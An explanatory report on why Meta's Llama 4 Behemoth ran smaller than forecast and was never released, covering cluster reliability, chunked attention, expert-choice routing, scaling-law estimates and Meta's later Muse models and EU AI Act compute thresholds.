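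Zuckerberg probably meant the 405B when he referred to "Llama 3" in his forecast on the July call. Meta had already released that model, and he had just praised it as the first open model at the frontier. In the same passage as the forecast, he called Llama 3 competitive with the most advanced models, which was true of the 405B but not of the 70B released in April 2024. If he meant that 70B, the largest Llama 3 model released that month, the forecast would come closer to Behemoth's estimated compute. Ten times the 70B's compute is 6.3×10^25 FLOP, near the middle of the plausible range for Behemoth.

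He could also have been counting everything that goes into a generation of models, including experiments, abandoned runs and post-training. Meta describes large-scale reinforcement learning for Behemoth, on a new system that assigned different models to separate GPUs and made training about ten times more efficient, but it gives no compute figure for this work. For the total to reach ten times the 405B's, Meta would have had to use more than five times as much compute on everything other than pre-training as it did on pre-training all three models, and nothing it has published suggests that it did.

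The most likely explanation is that Meta expected in mid-2024 to train a model with almost ten times the 405B's compute, but the largest Llama 4 model it announced had between one and three times the 405B's compute. It isn't publicly known whether Meta started a larger run and stopped it or never started one.

### Why was the run smaller?

Meta had enough chips for a larger run. When it announced two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each in March 2024, it said it aimed to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year (Meta, 2024). Behemoth used fewer than a tenth of that. Fortune (2024) put the company's expected capital spending for the year at $37 billion to $40 billion. Meta also needed GPUs to recommend posts, choose advertisements and run finished models. Susan Li, its finance chief, told investors on the July call that the company could move training capacity to those uses whenever they were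 worth more. But a run on 100,000 GPUs would still have left most of the planned H100s free for them.

Connecting the GPUs was harder. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication software that Meta built for Llama 4. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs doesn't fit in one building, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. When Meta's engineers explored training at the scale of Llama 4, they found Nvidia's standard software too slow over such distances, partly because it copied data into a temporary buffer before sending it. Meta's replacement sends data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. The new software shortened each training step by up to 12% and started jobs on 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times faster. Meta also rebuilt the network so that the links between pods can carry more than a third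 of the possible traffic, up from a seventh.

This work shows that Meta was serious about training on 100,000 GPUs, but not that it trained a Llama 4 model that way. Starting a job on 96,000 GPUs is much easier than keeping it running for months. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* says that training for newer models had grown to between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs, and cites the Llama 4 announcement, but the only GPU count in that announcement is 32K.

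The same paper gives the best evidence for why Meta might have stayed at 32,000 GPUs. According to Meta's engineers, ordinary synchronous training, in which one failure stops every GPU, works well up to about that number. At 100,000 GPUs, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes. Recovery is slower at that scale because finding a replacement, reconnecting the GPUs and completing the first step all take longer. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 minutes of work in every 18, or 44%.

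On those figures, a cluster with three times as many GPUs would have done only about 1.4 times as much work, because its GPUs would have been running 44% of the time instead of 96%.

Meta's remedy was to divide the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others carry on. Meta tested this once, briefly, on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, with 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs and a dense model of several trillion parameters. Each GPU ran at about 450 TFLOP/s. The engineers deliberately shut down one group, and the whole cluster stood still for about three minutes instead of ten. For the other seven minutes of a repair, 11 of the 12 groups would keep working, so the effective training time is

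(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 where it must mean 11/12. With 11/18 the result would be 68%.)

If this method was ready only after Meta had to commit to a design for Behemoth, 32,000 GPUs was a sensible limit. But the 44% figure depends on a surprisingly high failure rate. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, not every 18, and ordinary training would be effective 80% of the time even with ten-minute recoveries. About three times as many GPUs would then do about 2.5 times the work. Meta's engineers say the 18-minute figure comes from production data, so the larger cluster may have been less reliable per GPU, perhaps because it was new and spread over several buildings. On these numbers, failures would have made a run on 100,000 GPUs less efficient but still possible.

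Data may have been another limit. At Behemoth's ratio of 104 tokens per active parameter, a run of 3.1×10^26 FLOP would have needed about 710 billion active parameters and 73 trillion tokens, more than twice the stated minimum size of the data mixture. Meta could have trained on the data two or three times, which seems to do little harm in tests on much smaller datasets. Scout's 40 trillion tokens may already include some repetition. But the Llama 4 data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and a second pass over those may teach a model less than a second pass over an encyclopedia.

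Meta may also have had too little confidence in the design to scale it further. Patel and colleagues describe competing research directions with nobody to choose between them, and features that went into the model without proper tests at small scale. Without a forecast like the one it had made for the 405B, Meta would have taken a large risk by committing 100,000 GPUs for three months to its first mixture-of-experts flagship. This account relies on SemiAnalysis's judgement and unnamed sources, whereas Meta's own engineers documented the reliability problem. Both explanations could be true, and each problem would have made the other worse, since a team that is unsure of its design needs to stop and change things more often, and each stop wastes more GPU time on a run of 100,000 GPUs.

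## Why was Behemoth delayed and not released?

Meta has never publicly explained what happened to Behemoth, but unnamed people told reporters that it did poorly in the company's internal tests. By August 2025, four months after calling Behemoth one of the smartest language models in the world, Meta had reportedly abandoned it. The research firm SemiAnalysis blames four technical and organizational mistakes. Behemoth used too little extra compute for its delay to show that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, though some observers took it as a sign of that.

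### What Meta claimed in April 2025

In its preview, Meta said that Behemoth outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also claimed the best results of any "non-reasoning" model in mathematics, in multiple languages and on images. This comparison excluded reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which usually do better on such tests.

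Outsiders could not check these claims because the scores came from an unfinished version of Behemoth that only Meta could run. Meta was still training the model but had already post-trained that version. The company discarded 95% of its fine-tuning examples, compared with about half for the smaller models, and then used reinforcement learning on hard problems in mathematics, reasoning and code.

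That kind of training can raise scores on the tests Meta cited without improving a model as much on other tasks. If Meta's claims were accurate, Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on those tests with about a seventh of GPT-4.5's estimated pre-training compute, but it could still have disappointed people who used it for other work.

### The delays

In January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta's "larger model" was "looking good" and that the goal for Llama 4 was to lead (quoted in Willison, 2025). But Llama 4 was already behind schedule (Huang, *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups*, The Information) by the time Meta released the smaller models.

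On May 15, The Wall Street Journal reported in *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (Dow Jones, 2025) that Meta had first planned internally to release Behemoth in April, at its conference for AI developers. It moved the target to June and then to "fall or later". According to the article, engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. Some also worried that it wouldn't live up to Meta's public claims about it.

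All of this came from people the paper described as familiar with the matter, who also said that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team and were considering management changes. A Meta spokesman declined to comment. Meta had never publicly committed to a release date, so it missed only internal targets.

Those changes came in June, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On July 14 the New York Times reported that Wang and a few colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, one that outsiders can't download. The newspaper attributed this to "two people with knowledge of the matter", as quoted in Siegler's *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*.

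*Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), a summary of the New York Times report, adds that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance, and that the teams working on it stopped running new tests after Meta announced the new lab. The discussions about shifting to a closed model were preliminary, and Zuckerberg would have had to approve the shift.

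In reply, a Meta spokesperson said that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it would keep releasing leading open models. The spokesperson also said that Meta had not released everything it had developed in the past. According to a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana, the spokesperson did not comment on a possible move away from Behemoth.

On August 19, the New York Times reported that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch. Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025) and PC Gamer's *Looks like AI could be the new metaverse* both summarize that report, so they aren't separate evidence. Later events are consistent with the report: Meta released no language model for a year after Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, then began a new series with Muse Spark in April 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Meta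 is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*). As of October 2026, Meta is not known to have released Behemoth publicly or to have said that it cancelled the model.

The unnamed sources may have had their own motives. Siegler suspects that people inside Meta leaked the July discussions to influence the decision about open models. Members of a new lab also had reason to make the previous team's work look bad. But the Wall Street Journal reported similar complaints about Behemoth's performance a month before the new lab existed, so that rivalry can't explain all the complaints. Poor internal results are therefore the most credible reason for the delay. Meta probably also dropped the model in the end because its new leaders preferred to start over.

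### The dispute over Llama 4's benchmark scores

Meta faced a separate dispute over the scores of the two models it did release. Its announcement said "an experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That score put it in second place, according to R&D World, but Meta released a different version for download.

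LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena then tested the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. A social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* ranked the public version 32nd.

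Meta had some defense. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. Zuckerberg later acknowledged that Meta had submitted a version optimized for the test. Meta's head of generative AI denied a more serious accusation, that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions.

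Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had used different models for different tests to raise the scores. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* shows that he was referring to Maverick and Scout, not Behemoth. Using different versions of a model for different tests is also not the same as inventing results.

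The dispute matters for Behemoth because Meta published Behemoth's scores in the same announcement. If the team picked the best version of Maverick for each test, it could have done the same with Behemoth, which nobody else could run. LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". This may have made it harder for the Llama 4 team to argue for more time on Behemoth, though LeCun didn't make that connection in his published remarks.

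### What SemiAnalysis thinks went wrong

Writing for SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues name four main causes of what they call the failed run: chunked attention, expert-choice routing, poor data quality, and a lack of strategy and coordination in scaling up experiments. They introduce the list with "we believe" and name no sources. No one who worked on Behemoth is known to have publicly confirmed or denied these explanations. Outsiders can only check them for technical sense and for consistency with what Meta has published.

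### Chunked attention

In standard attention, each token can draw on every token before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Chunked attention reduces the computation by dividing the text into fixed-size blocks and letting each token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block.

Suppose that each word is one token and that the blocks are four tokens long:

Ana lent Ben money | so he thanked her

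The model reaches "he" and needs to work out who that is. What it can use depends on the type of attention:

| Type of attention | Tokens available at "he" |
|---|---|
| Standard | Ana, lent, Ben, money, so, he |
| Chunked, in blocks of four | so, he |
| Sliding window of four | Ben, money, so, he |

With chunked attention, "he" can't take in information from "Ben", even though they are only three tokens apart. A sliding window, which other developers use, avoids this because it moves forward with each token. It also lets information travel further from layer to layer. In one layer "so" can take in information from "lent", "Ben" and "money", and in the next layer "her" can get some of that information from "so". Adding more chunked layers doesn't make this possible with fixed chunks, because "so" can't take in anything from before the boundary in any of those layers.

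For a text of 131,072 tokens, using blocks of 8,192 tokens cuts the number of comparisons between tokens to about a sixteenth of what standard attention needs. Patel and colleagues say Meta wanted this saving so that Behemoth could handle long texts. Some of Behemoth's layers used attention across the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think there were too few of them to make up for the gaps.

They think the damage was worst for reasoning. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If it derives a result just before a boundary and needs it just after, most layers can't access it. They also believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed the problem early.

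Meta's material partly fits this explanation. It describes a mix of attention layers in Llama 4, but the only detail it gives is that some layers have no built-in information about word order. The released models also struggled with long texts. Meta advertised that Scout could handle ten million tokens, but R&D World describes a test in which it produced repetitive junk on an input of 20,000. Scout is much smaller than Behemoth, and the outside service running it may have set it up badly, so the test is weak evidence about Behemoth.

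Chunked attention could have made Behemoth a poor starting point for a reasoning model, but it is less likely to explain weak results on short tasks. A question from MMLU or GPQA is far shorter than 8,192 tokens, so a model that answers directly would never cross a boundary between blocks of that size.

### Expert-choice routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores every pair of token and expert. The usual method is token choice, in which the router sends each token to the expert or experts with the highest scores for it. In expert choice, which Google introduced in 2022, the router instead gives each expert the same number of tokens, choosing those with the highest scores for that expert.

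That number is

N = K × T / E

where T is the number of tokens, E is the number of experts and K is the average number of experts per token. With four tokens, two experts and an average of one expert per token, each expert gets two tokens. These made-up scores show how the two methods differ:

| Token | Score for expert A | Score for expert B | Token choice | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
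| the | 0.2 | 0.1 | A | neither |
| enzyme | 0.9 | 0.8 | A | A and B |
| binds | 0.7 | 0.3 | A | A |
| iron | 0.4 | 0.6 | B | B |

Token choice gives three tokens to expert A and one to expert B. If the experts are on different GPUs, B's GPU waits while A's finishes, and B also learns less because it processes fewer tokens. Expert choice gives each expert two tokens, so both GPUs are equally busy, but "enzyme" gets two experts and "the" gets none. Patel and colleagues argue that this uneven allocation of experts to tokens can make a model generalize less well.

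Expert choice causes a bigger problem once people start using the model. In their example, a training step covers 16 texts of about 8,000 tokens each, for a total of 131,072 tokens. With Behemoth's 16 experts and one expert per token, each expert would take the 8,192 tokens it scored highest. When the model answers users, however, it adds only one token at a time to each conversation. With 16 conversations, each expert would take one token out of 16, which is very different from selecting among 131,072 in training.

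The router also can't compare a token with later ones in the same text, as it did in training, because the model hasn't written them yet. Developers who train with expert choice therefore usually finish with token choice. Patel and colleagues say that Meta made this switch partway through Behemoth's training, and that the model ended up "meaningfully worse" than it would have been with token choice throughout.

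The mechanism is sound, and keeping 32,000 GPUs busy would have been a good reason to try expert choice. Meta's description of Maverick, in which each token goes to one of 128 routed experts, matches token choice. But that is the finished design of a different model, so it doesn't show how Meta trained Behemoth. Patel and colleagues don't measure the lost quality, which would have required Meta to train a comparable model with token choice from the start.

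### Training data

Patel and colleagues also say that during the run, Meta switched its training data from public collections such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, to pages gathered by its own web crawler. They think a company's own crawler is generally the better source. But Meta had not tested its cleaning process at this scale, and the team struggled to remove duplicates and low-quality text.

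Duplicated text wastes compute once the model has learned it. Changing the data during the run also makes problems harder to diagnose, because the training loss can rise or fall when the new text is harder or easier to predict, even if the model is no better or worse. If Meta changed the routing during the same run, its engineers would have had trouble telling the effects apart.

Meta has confirmed only the size of the Llama 4 data mixture, which was more than 30 trillion tokens. Any developer would have had difficulty finding that much good text. Patel and colleagues see Meta's investment in Scale AI as a direct response to its data problems, but Meta also wanted Wang and his engineers, so the deal isn't strong evidence of those problems.

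They add that Meta, unlike other leading developers, doesn't use YouTube videos or transcripts. This is probably a minor cause, since the 405B may also have been trained without them and still came close to the best models of its time. But video may matter more for Behemoth, which Meta trained on images and video as well as text.

### Untested design choices

The fourth cause that Patel and colleagues name is organizational. They say Meta left the competition between research directions unsettled and added features without proper ablations. In an ablation, developers train otherwise identical models with and without one feature to measure its effect. They repeat these tests on a "ladder" of increasingly large models, because a feature that helps a small model may not help a large one.

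Meta made six changes at once with Llama 4. It built its first mixture-of-experts family, trained on text and images together from the start, used FP8, rearranged the attention layers, adopted a new way to set learning rates and rebuilt post-training. Using or omitting each change gives 64 possible combinations, far more than anyone could test at a large scale. For the 405B, Meta had kept the design close to Llama 2's and had avoided a mixture of experts for the sake of stability. Wolfe notes in *Llama 4* that large mixture-of-experts models complicate both training and use.

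Meta did do some careful small-scale work. It says the settings it chose with its new learning-rate method carried over well to different model sizes, batch sizes and amounts of data. But good experiments can still give misleading results. Patel and colleagues describe how OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on its internal code, which it assumed the model had never seen. The model seemed to be generalizing well, but in the middle of the run OpenAI discovered that some of that code had been copied from public sources and that the model had memorized it.

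This is the only one of the four causes with some support from a named former employee. Tian Yuandong, a former research director at FAIR, Meta's older research group, said that a shortage of computing resources had caused internal conflicts as language models became the industry's focus (The Star, *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher*, 2025). His remarks are consistent with Meta running rival projects without clearly deciding between them, but he was speaking about Meta's AI work in general, not Behemoth's design.

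Some accounts also mention that 11 of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper had left Meta by May 2025. But a different team built the later Llama models, so these departures can't directly explain what happened to Behemoth.

### How much better should Behemoth have been?

Behemoth was reportedly barely better than earlier models. Whether that is evidence that scaling had failed depends on how much improvement the extra compute should have brought.

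Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute, provided the developer uses it well. By the usual estimate, Behemoth had 1.36 times the 405B's compute, and 1.36^(−0.05) is about 0.985. The loss should therefore have fallen by about 1.5%. Ten times the compute, which is roughly what Zuckerberg had forecast, should have lowered it by about 11%.

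The table adds two other measures. One is Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula, starting from the 405B's predicted loss. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assuming it keeps rising by 4.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, as it did between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B.

| Compute relative to the 405B | Basis | Fall in loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Fall in loss, Epoch AI's refit | Gain in ECI points |
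|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 times | Usual estimate | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| 1.8 times | About 7×10^25 FLOP | 2.9% | 0.4% | 1.2 |
| 4 times | Usual estimate, adjusted for sparsity | 6.7% | 0.9% | 2.8 |
| 10 times | Zuckerberg's forecast | 10.9% | 1.3% | 4.6 |

The two loss formulas give very different percentages because Kaplan and colleagues' formula lets the loss fall toward zero, while the Chinchilla formula includes a part that no model can remove. At this scale, that part makes up 96% of the predicted loss. But both formulas predict that increasing compute by about a third should bring only about 15% of the improvement that a tenfold increase would.

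These figures also hold only if the developer divides the compute well between parameters and tokens. Behemoth had fewer active parameters than the 405B and probably about twice as much data. If it had been a dense model with 288 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's refit would give a loss of 1.8915, less than 0.1% below the 405B's 1.8926.

Behemoth's advantage was supposed to come from its mixture-of-experts design. If sparsity made each operation as effective as three in a dense model, loss should have fallen by about 6.7% under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, more than half the improvement expected from ten times the compute. Meta also had about nine months between the 405B's release and Behemoth's preview to improve its data and training methods. Its successive 70B models gained five ECI points in eight months with little or no extra pre-training compute.

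The extra compute alone should have produced only a small improvement, but Behemoth as a whole should have improved by more than that. If staff were right that it didn't, Meta's design and training choices probably didn't produce the expected gains. A moderate mistake could easily have cancelled the benefit of the extra compute. By Epoch AI's refit, if the model had learned nothing from a fifth of the 30 trillion tokens, its loss would have been about 0.002 higher, which is half the reduction expected from 1.36 times the compute.

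The Wall Street Journal's sources didn't specify which "prior versions" Behemoth had failed to improve on. They may have meant the 405B, or Maverick, which took less than a twentieth of Behemoth's compute to train but had learned from Behemoth's output. Even if Behemoth was far ahead of the 405B, its release would have been hard to justify if it was only slightly better than Maverick, which was much cheaper to run.

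Even a successful Behemoth might not have led for long. A generous estimate of its ECI score is about 137, which adds 2.8 points for effective compute and five for better methods to the 405B's 129.0. That is just below GPT-4.5's 137.6. By the autumn of 2025, Behemoth would have had to compete with GPT-5, which scores 150. Each delay therefore made a release less attractive, whatever its cause.

### The case that returns were diminishing

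People who think scaling had run into trouble can also point to problems that other developers had with their largest models in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had expected GPT-5 around the middle of 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal, but the work fell behind schedule. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would release the model as GPT-4.5 instead. Anthropic had announced a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but still hadn't released it. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a researcher at New York University, told the Journal that progress was "quite small across all the labs, all the models".

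In *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, Nusca (2025) interpreted this as engineers reaching the limit of the current approach. Tian also expressed doubts about traditional scaling laws. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) wrote that scaling still worked at the start of 2025 but hardly changed what models were like to use, except for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

The strongest evidence for this view is GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with the tenfold increase in compute that Meta had only planned, yet OpenAI withdrew the model from its API before the end of the year. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's developments, notes that the models with the largest pre-training runs were all outperformed by models that apparently had smaller runs and better post-training.

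The scaling laws lead to a similar argument. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, a developer has to multiply its compute by ten for each 11% reduction in loss. Each step therefore becomes harder to afford even if the law holds perfectly. On this view, Meta's staff may simply have found that a real improvement was too small to be worth the cost.

### What Behemoth can and can't tell us about scaling

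The first problem with using Behemoth as evidence is that it probably had between one and three times the 405B's compute, so it can't show what a tenfold increase would have done. OpenAI, the only developer in this comparison that did use ten times as much, got a clear improvement. GPT-4.5 scored 8.6 ECI points above the 405B, compared with the 4.6 expected from compute at the Llama 3.1 rate. Even allowing for better methods, the result gives no sign that extra compute had stopped improving models.

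The cost of running large models also explains much of why Behemoth was delayed and not released. *AI in 2025* argues that in 2025 it wasn't worth offering models with around four trillion parameters to the public, or turning them into reasoning models, because of the price of running them and the limits of the available hardware rather than a breakdown of scaling laws. One bottleneck was fast memory. Behemoth was about half that size, but storing its two trillion parameters at 8 bits each would still fill 25 H100s, while Maverick fits on one server with eight.

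Reasoning models make this problem worse because they write much more text per answer. In 2025, a developer choosing a model to offer the public could get more from a smaller model with extensive reinforcement learning than from a very large one without it. This supports the narrower claim about diminishing returns that, for a time, an extra dollar improved models more when spent on post-training than on pre-training. It doesn't mean that larger models had stopped improving.

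The Llama 4 recipe also seems to have been inefficient. Wong's *Meta's New Model* reports that Meta's next model, Muse Spark, matches Maverick with about a tenth of the compute. If better methods could save that much within a year, Meta had a good reason to start again instead of repairing Behemoth.

A proper test of whether scaling failed would compare Behemoth's final loss with a forecast from smaller models of the same design. Meta made such a forecast for the 405B, but it has published neither a forecast nor a final loss for Behemoth. Without them, poor execution remains the better explanation, because it explains why Behemoth fell short while other developers were getting large gains from the same type of design. The details of what went wrong still depend on SemiAnalysis and anonymous sources.

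## What has Meta disclosed about training compute since Behemoth?

As far as outsiders know, Meta has not published a compute total for any language model since it previewed Behemoth. Its reputation for documenting its training runs rests mainly on the 405B. Llama 4 came with a blog post and a model card instead of a full technical paper, and Meta has said even less about how it trained the Muse models that followed. A dash in this table means that there is no known public figure:

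| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | GPU-hours | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | 30.84 million | Up to 16,384 H100s |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 17 billion active, 109 billion total | About 40 trillion | Calculable | 5.0 million | H100s |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17 billion active, 400 billion total | About 22 trillion | Calculable | 2.38 million | H100s |
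| Llama 4 Behemoth | Preview only | 288 billion active, nearly 2 trillion total | Unclear | – | – | 32K GPUs, type not stated |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | – | – | Relative claim only | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (open weights) | October 2026 | 42 billion active, 816 billion total | – | – | – | – |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | October 2026 | – | – | – | – | Prometheus data center |
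| Muse Ember | November 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |

The decline began with Llama 4, before Meta reorganized its AI work in the summer of 2025.

### What "an order of magnitude less compute" means

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Williams, the new team had started work on it by August 2025, under the code name Avocado, and finished pre-training by the end of December. Pre-training therefore took about five months at most, but calculating the total compute would also require the number of chips. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods at launch.

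Meta's one statement about pre-training compute is in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which claims that the company can match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". To get this figure, Meta trained a series of small models with its new methods, fitted a scaling law to them, and compared how much training compute the old and new methods needed to reach the same performance.

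Maverick's training took about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. If the new methods are ten times as efficient, Meta could now train an equally capable model with about 2.2×10^23 FLOP. But Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, so it was far more capable than Maverick. The efficiency claim therefore doesn't establish how much compute Meta used to train Muse Spark, which could be less than Maverick's or many times more.

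Some accounts don't make this difference clear. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark itself matches Maverick's capabilities with a tenth of the processing, which sounds like a description of Muse Spark's training run. Fortune (2026) more carefully attributes the saving to Meta's improved methods.

The efficiency claim also has some gaps:

- Meta extrapolated from small models. If performance improves faster with compute under one set of methods than under the other, the saving changes with scale, and a factor of ten at Maverick's level could be larger or smaller for a frontier model.
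- Maverick learned from Behemoth's output, and Meta doesn't say whether it counted Behemoth's work. Adding a forward pass through Behemoth for every token would raise Maverick's total to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP. A tenth of that is almost seven times as much as a tenth of Maverick's own training.
- The comparison covers only pre-training. Meta also shows Muse Spark improving steadily with more reinforcement learning, but it measures that compute in training steps. Without knowing how much text the model writes and processes in each step, outsiders can't convert steps into FLOP.

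### More about risks, less about training

Meta's 158-page *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, lists no chapter on architecture, training data or compute in its table of contents. The report covers dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse, and the model's behavior. Meta concluded that Muse Spark would probably count as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards. It also reported that the model solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a hacking test, while Anthropic reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

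These results are more useful than a FLOP count for judging whether a model is safe to release. A regulator can tell from the 405B's compute total that the model deserves attention, but not what it can do. However, the results are little help in working out how much capability Meta gets from a given amount of compute, because they come without a training total.

Meta has done the same with later versions. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presents that model as a significant upgrade in coding, tool use and computer use. A separate evaluation report describes how Meta tested it.

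### What the open weights reveal

On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of one of the Muse Spark models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2.

The number of active parameters is half of what the formula needs. The number of tokens is still missing, but each guess gives a total:

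| Tokens | Basis for the guess | Pre-training FLOP | Share of the 405B's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | About the same as Llama 3.1 | 3.8×10^24 | 10% |
| 22 trillion | Same as Maverick | 5.5×10^24 | 15% |
| 40 trillion | Same as Scout | 1.0×10^25 | 27% |
| 151 trillion | Needed to equal the 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 100% |

Meta would have had to train Muse Spark 1.2 on about 151 trillion tokens to match the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, almost four times the largest token count it has given for any of these models. So Muse Spark 1.2 almost certainly took less pre-training compute than the 405B, which Meta released more than two years earlier, though reinforcement learning may have added a lot of compute.

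The first Muse Spark may well have been the same size, because Meta says version 1.1 builds on it and three months is a short time to pre-train a replacement. But Meta isn't known to have confirmed that the two versions share a pre-trained model.

### Watermelon becomes Muse Wonder

Meta's next large model was code-named Watermelon. According to Infobae's *Nueva IA de Meta será tan poderosa que igualará a OpenAI* (2026), Alexandr Wang told staff at an internal meeting that the model was using an order of magnitude more compute than Avocado and had already matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on internal benchmarks. Meta had not published the model's architecture or parameter count.

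Meta released the model on October 12, 2026, in two versions, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Fried (2026) confirms in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that these were Watermelon. She adds that Meta wouldn't say whether it would release the weights.

If the estimates of 3.8×10^24 to 1.0×10^25 FLOP for Muse Spark are right, Wang's remark suggests that Meta's new flagship took roughly ten times as much, or 3.8×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP. That is nearly the same as the plausible range for Behemoth, so the new flagship may have used no more pre-training compute than Behemoth, which Meta abandoned in 2025.

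This estimate is weak because it assumes that the first Muse Spark had 42 billion active parameters and that Meta trained it on an ordinary amount of data. It also relies on a press account of an internal meeting, and Wang may have included reinforcement learning or counted only one of the two versions.

The hardware allows for a much larger run. In Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company says it trained both versions at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data center in Ohio. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026) reports that Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that Meta plans to expand it to about a million. If 200,000 of them ran for 60 days at the 405B's rate of 400 TFLOP/s each, they would perform

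200,000 × (400×10^12) × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 4.1×10^26 FLOP

or about 11 times the 405B's total, and newer chips would do more. But this is only what the site could do. Meta hasn't said how many of the GPUs trained Muse Wonder, or for how long, and some of them could have been running other jobs.

Meta has described what the larger scale achieved without saying how much larger it was. It compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it had not. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones. Meta attributes this to its "larger, stronger base models". The result could be evidence about the effect of pre-training compute, but "stronger" could also mean better data or a better design, and Meta chose both groups of tasks.

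In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta promises a full report "soon". Meta says the report will include additional safety evaluations, so it may not cover compute either.

On November 9, 2026, Meta launched Muse Ember, the smallest Muse model, which it trained with the help of Muse Wonder Full, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). If that help was distillation, a compute total for Muse Ember alone would leave out the compute used by its teacher model, as Maverick's total does.

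### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. By Meta's figure, training the 405B took 3.8 times the threshold.

The Act's preamble counts compute from fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other work intended to improve a model before release, as well as from pre-training. Muse Spark 1.2 would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold from pre-training alone at about 40 trillion tokens, and with fewer tokens if its reinforcement learning was extensive. Maverick's own training is well below the threshold, but the model could be above it if regulators also counted the compute Behemoth used as its teacher.

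Most of the information that the Act requires goes to regulators or business customers:

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model has reached the threshold, or will reach it | The Commission, within two weeks |
| Compute, training time, parameter count and energy use | The Commission's AI Office, on request |
| Architecture and parameter count | Companies that build the model into their products |
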